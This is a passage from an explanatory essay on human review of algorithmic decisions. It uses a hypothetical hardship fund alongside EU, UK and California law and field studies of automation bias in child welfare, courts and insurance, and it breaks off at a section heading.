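Replacing one of two human readers could also reduce the chance that anybody notices something unusual. Suppose only one reader in five would recognise that an essay about "helping out at home" describes a teenager running a household. That reader would give it a 10, while the other four and the model would give it a 5. The chance that at least one reader notices is 36% (1 − 0.8²) with two human readers, but 20% with one human reader and the model. Even when the reader does notice, the second person the university calls in will probably miss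 it.

A different model might reverse this result by noticing something most readers miss. The new arrangement would then be better than the old one, at least when the reader brought in to resolve the disagreement could see it too. Someone with different information, such as a teacher who knows about the parent's illness, is more likely to correct a shared mistake than another scorer with the same file.

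### Why a confident model refers the wrong cases

Referral looks like the most efficient design, since people read only the cases that are difficult for the model. Sterz and colleagues describe a version called *conformal prediction*. The model returns a set of possible answers, and its developers adjust it so that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people did better when they could choose only from the set.

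In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 flat statements deserve a 4 and 10 deserve an 11. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it will be about 90% confident in a 4 for every statement. A set containing only the 4 then meets a 90% guarantee, so the system refuses all 100 applicants and no caseworker opens a file. The model's confidence is accurate, because 90 of the 100 do deserve a 4, but the fund still turns away 10 people who badly need help.

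A stricter guarantee may not help, because the guarantee normally applies to all applicants together. Suppose the fund has 900 other applicants, and the model's sets contain the right score for every one. The system has then covered 990 of 1,000 cases, which is above a 95% target, even though all ten failures involve people who wrote flat statements.

Confidence measures how clearly a case fits what the model has learned, so it can be high for an unusual case that resembles common ones. The model may treat the violent partner's job at the council housing office as an ordinary detail and score the case with no drop in confidence. Referral is better at catching cases where the model has detected a conflict, such as a statement that mentions both a safe place to stay and a partner who knows the address.

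The fund could also refer cases based on their content, however confident the model is. It might send a caseworker every statement that mentions violence, or in which the applicant shares a bank account with someone they have left. A caseworker would then see some of the ten, but only those whose circumstances the fund had anticipated.

### Gates and switches

Two of these designs may look the same to the reviewer. One system might show a caseworker each refusal and wait for approval before sending the letter. Another might show the same refusals but send the letters at five o'clock unless the caseworker objects. If the caseworker is off sick, the first system sends no letters and the second sends them all.

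In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. In their terms, a person is *in the loop* if it can't, and *on the loop* if it would produce a decision anyway but they can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Approval puts the reviewer in the loop even if they approve everything, and double scoring does the same for the human scorer if the system needs their score. Monitoring, audit and appeal put people on the loop. Referral puts a caseworker in the loop only for the cases it selects.

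The timing of human intervention also matters. Someone who can step in before a decision takes effect can spare the applicant from it, while a weekly audit of letters already sent can only improve later decisions. People can also limit in advance what the system may do. For example, the fund's trustees could forbid it to refuse anyone who reports violence.

Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person's approval for each decision doesn't necessarily make that person an overseer. Oversight requires someone who is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A caseworker who must click "approve" 200 times a day is essential to the process but may provide no oversight. Being part of the process can also make it harder to judge from outside, so Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions. This is a reason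 to combine designs rather than choose one.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet to be effective in overseeing a system.

*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference. The overseer of an AI tool that assesses university applications may have enough of it if they can overwrite or disregard the tool's output and report problems to the supplier. The paper contrasts real power with "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the result. An Australian assessor who can write observations that can't affect the level of funding has something close to a pseudo-option.

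*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The hardship fund's caseworker needs to know what the model tends to get wrong, what is in the file, and what will happen if they change the score. They don't need to know how the model calculates the score.

*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues mention that people can lack it when they are severely sleep-deprived, or when their job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.

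*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. The paper's extreme example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. Ordinary incentives can also discourage proper review. If caseworkers have to write a report only when they change a score, some may accept scores they think are wrong. *Role conflicts* can have the same effect, for example when a manager asks a caseworker both to check for unfair refusals and to keep spending down.

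Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so the list is useful for deciding whom to blame. A caseworker with 30 seconds per file lacks epistemic access to most of what is in it, so the responsibility for a missed fact lies mainly with whoever set the pace. Overseers seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a drone that crashed, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

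The conditions are hard to use as a checklist because they don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues left them vague on purpose, since the requirements differ between a factory robot and an admissions tool. But a caseworker who shares the model's mistake about flat statements lacks knowledge they need, possibly without the caseworker or the fund realizing it. The fund can check a job description to see whether its caseworkers have the authority to change scores, but it would have to test them on cases to find out whether they know enough.

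### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

European law has had special rules for automated decisions for decades. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person, such as refusing them a social benefit, or "similarly significantly" affect them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which many hardship statements contain.

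Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Official guidelines from 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token review, so an organisation can't avoid the article by having someone approve decisions without assessing them.

Separating the score from the decision does not necessarily avoid the rules on automated decisions either. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, produced credit scores, and other companies decided what to do with them. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. If a contractor scored statements for the hardship fund and the fund's caseworkers almost always followed the scores, the contractor's score might count as the decision, even though a caseworker signed every letter.

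When caseworkers change 1% of scores, the phrase leaves open whether they rely too heavily on the model or the model is right 99% of the time. To find out, an organisation would need other evidence, such as how long caseworkers spend on a file and whether they consult anything besides the score.

The same court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to them. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret has to put its case to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

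On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has ended the violations but has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

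Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A draft compromise between member states appeared to drop that rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can't start until the European Parliament also has a position. Until the two institutions agree, the existing article applies.

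### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Systems that assess people for education, jobs or credit can be high-risk.

Baum and Laux argue that this may protect people better than the GDPR does. Under the wording of Article 22, the test is whether a human was part of the decision, so a reviewer who approves everything might satisfy it. Under Article 14, the test is whether the human could oversee the system effectively. The difference is smaller in practice, because the guidelines on Article 22 already reject token reviews. But Article 14 does place a duty on whoever builds the system. A caseworker can hardly oversee a system effectively if the software shows only a number and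 an "approve" button.

That duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems that the Act lists by use, including those in education and employment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The reasons given in the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A university in the EU that starts scoring essays with AI this winter has to comply with the GDPR immediately, but Article 14 won't apply for another year.

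### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has loosened its rules on when organisations may automate decisions and defined more closely what counts as an automated decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

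Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what this requires. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
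- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

This list overlaps with the first two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access, but it omits tiredness and motives. A trained and authorised caseworker at the end of a ten-hour shift could therefore appear to meet its requirements.

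Under the guidance, designing the system also doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. Neither does entering the data, which is most of what Australia's assessors do for the classification algorithm. A person has to check each decision before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked.

An organisation can easily apply these tests to the wrong step. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital where software sorts arriving patients by urgency. A doctor will eventually see each patient, but if nobody meaningfully reviews the sorting, the software decides who waits. At the hardship fund, a caseworker who carefully reads every application above the cut-off has no part in the decision to refuse the rest.

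Fixed-rule systems are harder to classify. Under the guidance, software that only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own, but an automatic evaluation of someone's entitlement to a benefit is an automated decision. A system that adds up points from a long care assessment seems closer to the second example, although people wrote all its rules.

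The ICO published the guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Organisations need the guidance because, in an impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California's rule and what the tests leave out

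California has adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" that apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't cover technology if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, so a small charity's hardship fund would normally fall outside them.

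The British and Californian tests are easier to pass when a person takes part in each decision. Having a caseworker approve every score can pass if the caseworker really considers the file. Double scoring probably passes more easily, since the reader has to judge the essay to produce a score. Referral passes for the cases it refers, while the others remain solely automated. Under the UK draft, an audit fails because it is a spot check, and monitoring fails because it doesn't affect individual decisions. An appeal comes too late to count as involvement in the original decision, although it can provide the human intervention that people may ask for afterwards.

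Passing the legal test doesn't show how many mistakes a design catches. Double scoring at the hardship fund could satisfy the UK criteria even if both scorers took four points off every flat statement. An audit in which a caseworker phoned 50 refused applicants might reveal this pattern within a week, but it wouldn't make any of the refusals less automated in law.

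## How reviewers behave when they are shown a score

Studies of child-protection offices and courts, along with online experiments, seem to conflict on whether reviewers change the scores that need changing. Hotline workers in Pennsylvania partly compensated for a software fault that distorted the scores they saw, while doctors at a US insurer reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused.

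### Relying on a score too much, or only for some people

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two mistakes it causes. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Suppose the hardship fund's applicant mentions that their violent partner works in the council housing office, and the model still gives the statement a 5. A caseworker makes an omission error if they skim past that line because nothing drew attention to it, and a commission error if they read it, think it sounds serious and still refuse the grant because of the 5.

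The usual explanation is that agreeing saves effort. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes the bias as a mental shortcut: people follow the recommendation instead of looking for information. It cites research suggesting that people rely on this shortcut less when their mental workload is lighter or when they expect to answer for their decisions. Time pressure and complex tasks strengthen the bias. A caseworker is therefore most likely to rely on the score late in the day, with a long and confusing file, when the fund most needs the caseworker's own judgment.

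Reviewers may also treat the same score differently depending on whom it concerns. *Selective adherence* means following a score when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it doesn't. A caseworker who thinks young men exaggerate might immediately accept a 5 for a young man but reread the file when a mother of three gets the same score. *Selective override* means departing from the score more often for some groups than for others, whether or not stereotypes are the cause.

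A fund can't see either pattern in its overall override rate. If caseworkers change 10% of all scores, they may be changing 10% of the scores in each half of the applicant pool, or 18% in one half and 2% in the other.

### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline provided an accidental test of automation bias. After the county launched its screening tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20, a fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, including zeros in place of the actual values in a family's records. As a result, some of the scores workers saw differed from those the model would have produced with correct data. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

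Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labels some of the highest-scoring reports "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. They were evidently responding to something besides the label, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports.

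"Wrong" here means different from the corrected score, which could itself be mistaken about the child. Still, the result is good evidence that these workers didn't simply obey the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it may have helped that the workers knew what the caller had said, could open the county's records, which still held the correct data, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

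That last advantage may disappear as staff turn over. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job without scores. This doesn't necessarily make their decisions worse, since the senior workers may have been wrong more often. But a hardship fund that hires all its caseworkers after installing the model will have nobody who has scored a statement without it.

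### Whether workers narrowed the racial gap

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparities the tool would have produced on its own. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data the county later sent the team. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

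This meets the definition of selective override, because workers departed from the tool far more often in favour of not investigating Black children. Whether that was fair depends on their reasons. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and thought a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present. If old records reflect past policing more than a child's safety today, discounting them corrects an unfairness in the score.

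The word "reduce" needs some care, though, because the gap was only 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. The workers mostly kept that gap, and the larger one would have come from a policy that the county never adopted. Under that policy, the county would also have investigated 58% of all children, more than the workers did, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

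The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think their data can't show which was more accurate, partly because the test measured how well each predicted the tool's own targets, while the workers were trying to decide whether a family needed a visit now.

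### A trial that measured harm to children

Hospital records avoid that problem because they don't depend on how the child-welfare agency defines success. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which reports to investigate. For randomly selected households, the team could look up a score predicting whether each child would enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the screen showed no score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

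Children whose teams had access to the score did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and intentional harm. The improvement was small (0.05 standard deviations), and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 22 if the score had no effect. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). Children whose teams should have had the score but temporarily couldn't access it did no better than the comparison group.

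The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at each level of the score, not by following the score. They investigated no more families overall and were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score already summarizing a family's history, they paid more attention to recent changes at home. The score didn't capture those changes because it didn't use the current allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law required an investigation.

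Access to the score may also have reduced a racial disparity. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores much more often than other children with similar scores. The rates were close when teams could see it. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done by itself. This estimate is the weakest part of the case for human review because it comes from modelling. The trial had no group of children for whom the algorithm decided alone, which would have been illegal and impractical.

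Other agencies may not see a similar benefit. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied about 130,000 observations from a county where, because of a technical limitation, only morning teams could see the score. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. The comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial because morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different reports. But Vaithianathan helped develop tools of this kind, so the modest result doesn't come from someone sceptical of them.

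### Judges with their own aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert someone, overall incarceration didn't fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

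Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the tool completely, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. These overrides look like mistakes when measured by predicted reoffending, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would consider them just. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

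In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Statewide, however, the researchers found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities.

In a second example, Kentucky began recommending in June 2011 that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without *money bail*, a sum that a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges also took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

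That explanation puts the difference inside each judge's head, but Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that it lay mainly between judges. Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, largely because judges in places with more Black defendants followed the recommendations less. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share of recommendations followed, for everyone |
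| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 90 | 10 | 80% |
| Judge B | 50 | 50 | 40% |

Neither judge treats defendants differently by race, but 66% of the white defendants (92 of 140) benefit, compared with 47% of the Black defendants (28 of 60). Training each judge to avoid stereotypes wouldn't close this gap. A similar gap could appear at the hardship fund if one town's office trusts the model and the next town's doesn't.

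### What it costs to disagree

Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels before June 2011, so they learned little about defendants from the new law that they couldn't already have known. They mainly learned what the state wanted them to do. In the later version of the study, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% among cases near the cut-off.

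The likely reason is blame. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who Decides?*, a judge's mistake is visible only when someone the judge released commits a crime or misses court. If the judge sets bail that a harmless person can't pay, nobody learns that this person would have come back. Once the legislature recommended release, it shared the blame for the visible mistakes.

The incentives at a hardship fund may be the opposite. A caseworker who raises a 5 to an 8 puts their name on a grant that an auditor may question. If they leave the 5 alone, they can point to the model, and anyone wrongly refused is unlikely to appear in any report. If only overrides require a written report, leaving the score alone is quicker as well as safer for the caseworker.

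Public scrutiny doesn't reliably correct this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Some laboratory research has found that people may look at more evidence when they have to answer for their decisions, but these judges seem to have looked for the decision easiest to defend.

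### Targets, workload and 1.2 seconds per case

An employer can also discourage disagreement without forbidding it. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, then part of UnitedHealth Group, wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, but an employee with a target for matching a tool's predictions has little reason to look for patients they don't fit.

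Too much work has a similar effect. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 written test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline grades or at the kinds of answer the model tended to misjudge. The workshops recorded how people felt about the task, so they don't show which approach catches more errors. But 15 seconds is at best enough to read a short answer, and a statement about leaving a violent home may run to several pages.

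The best-known case of review in name only comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's PXDX software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for with that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said they could submit 50 refusals in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

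At 1.2 seconds per claim, reviewing all 300,000 claims took about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for a single doctor. The doctors had the authority to overturn a refusal and the medical training to judge one, but they could not weigh a patient's circumstances in that time.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX used simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that doctors reviewed claims only after treatment, so the process did not deny anyone care. These points matter for how much harm the system did, but they don't show that a doctor considered each case, and a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still get the bill. Appeals would not have caught most errors either, because Cigna estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

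### Experiments with officials, recruiters and lenders

Because researchers control what each person sees, experiments can show what a reviewer would have decided without the score, which field studies rarely do. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, and had to decide which teacher's contract a school shouldn't renew.

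People followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers reported no evidence of automation bias. This test is narrow, because someone who defers too much to any confident adviser would pass it. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it counted against a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

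The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result is encouraging evidence of what people can do when they are alert to a problem, but it gives little indication of how long they will stay alert.

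*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by an AI system. About 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between job candidates or loan applicants with the help of AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

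*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured in up to 90% of cases. The participants evidently had no strong racial preference of their own in this task, so a fund that selects fair-minded caseworkers may still get biased decisions if the scores are biased.

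Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). Giving caseworkers a good model will therefore probably improve their decisions, but adding caseworkers to a model that already outperforms them may make the decisions worse.

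Results varied around this average depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust a machine's answer.

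### Whether written explanations help

The Allegheny tool gave workers only a number, but a language model can add a paragraph of reasons. Several experiments suggest that these reasons mostly make reviewers more likely to agree with the score, even though they seem to give reviewers something to check.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found the same effect among 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model linked to sources or when its explanation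 visibly contradicted itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from explanations.

Explanations can help when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people relied less on the AI's mistakes. An explanation of a hardship score rarely makes checking easier. Suppose the model writes, "The applicant is staying with a friend and does not describe continuing danger." The caseworker can find the friend in the applicant's statement, so the explanation looks sound. But it leaves out the partner's job at the housing office, and the caseworker would have to read the whole statement to notice, just as they would without the explanation.

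None of these experiments used intimate accounts of hardship, so they are indirect evidence about the fund, but they do suggest a better format. For each rubric item, the model could quote the lines it relied on and list any facts it couldn't find, such as whether the partner knows the new address. A caseworker can check a quotation in seconds and phone about a missing fact. A fluent paragraph justifying a 5 is harder to use because it can sound just as convincing when the right score is 11.

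### Why some reviewers catch more mistakes than others

Much of the conflict in this evidence comes from differences in what reviewers knew. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

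Child-welfare workers had information their tools lacked in every case, because the tools did not use the current allegation. This limits how far the good results from Allegheny and Colorado apply to language models. The hardship fund's model receives the same statement as the caseworker, who would have to phone the applicant or check another document to get information the model lacks.

The timing of the score also matters. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Teams with access to a score were supposed to look at it only after reaching their own assessment. This apparently protected them from automation bias, since the score changed only two decisions, but it also meant the score had little influence. Teams did not question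 scores that agreed with their assessment, and they ignored scores in the middle of the range, with one worker calling a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score disagreed with them, they usually looked for faults in the tool.

Some of their reasons were good, such as that the tool had no data on the injury in the current report. Others were mistaken, as when workers expected a high score because of a parent's criminal record, which the tool didn't use. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, by contrast, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before settling on a decision, which may be part of why it helped them. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two counties also differed in other ways and Eiermann and colleagues did not measure what happened to the children. A fund that has its caseworkers score first should at least decide what happens when the two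 scores differ, because otherwise caseworkers will probably keep their own.

The Douglas County teams also had time to disagree, averaging about 12 minutes per report. Cigna's doctors would have had no time to use the information in patients' files even if they had known all of it.

Reviewers also need feedback, or they can't tell good overrides from bad ones. Like Kentucky's judges, the fund's caseworkers may hear about their mistakes only when they were too lenient, for instance from an auditor who questions a grant. A caseworker who gets only this feedback will probably become stricter over the years and believe the strictness comes from experience. To correct that, the fund would have to contact some of the people it refused, a few months after the refusal, and tell the caseworker who signed the letter what had happened to them.

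## What a review step can and cannot guarantee

If the hardship fund gives its caseworkers time to read and phone, and later tells them what happened to the people they refused, it will probably want to mention this in its letters. It could offer a *guarantee of procedure*, such as "A named caseworker read your statement, could have changed the result and wrote down their reasons", or a *guarantee of outcome*, such as "Our reviewers make wrong decisions rarer". The fund could keep either promise and break the other, because a conscientious caseworker may read every page and still make the scores worse, while a better model could reduce the fund's mistakes without anyone reading anything.

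A fund can guarantee every applicant that a person will read their file, and anyone whose file went unread can complain. A guarantee of fewer errors applies only to applicants as a group, so even if review halves the fund's errors, the applicant who scored 5 may still have the wrong score.

Procedure is also easier to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers work with the system for a set time and count the errors they catch. The checklist is easy to apply, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. The empirical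 test takes expertise, its results may not apply elsewhere, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after each update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with empirical testing, for example by running a test only when the checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but a tidy log of names and reasons will give a clear checklist result whether or not the reviews do any good. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, is stricter. It treats human review as a control that must itself be tested directly, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

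### How review can add errors

Meehl's broken-leg example led to the point that a reviewer must be much likelier to change a wrong score than a right one. The same reasoning gives the error rate after review. Let *e* be the share of the model's scores that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right scores that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

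Two hypothetical reviewers each check 10,000 of a model's scores. In each set, 5% of the scores are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40% of those.

| | Spoils 3% of right scores | Spoils 1% of right scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong scores before review | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Right scores spoiled | 285 | 95 |
| Wrong scores after review | 585 | 395 |
| Scores changed in total | 485 | 295 |

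The reviewers are equally good at catching mistakes, but one of them leaves the fund with more errors than it started with. Review helps only if *d*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is again 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong scores therefore helps only if they spoil less than about 2.1% of right ones.

Even the better reviewer changes 95 people's scores from right to wrong. Some of them will have lost a grant. The fund may reasonably accept this because 200 others gained a correct score, but it can't tell those 95 that review protected them.

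### What a random audit adds

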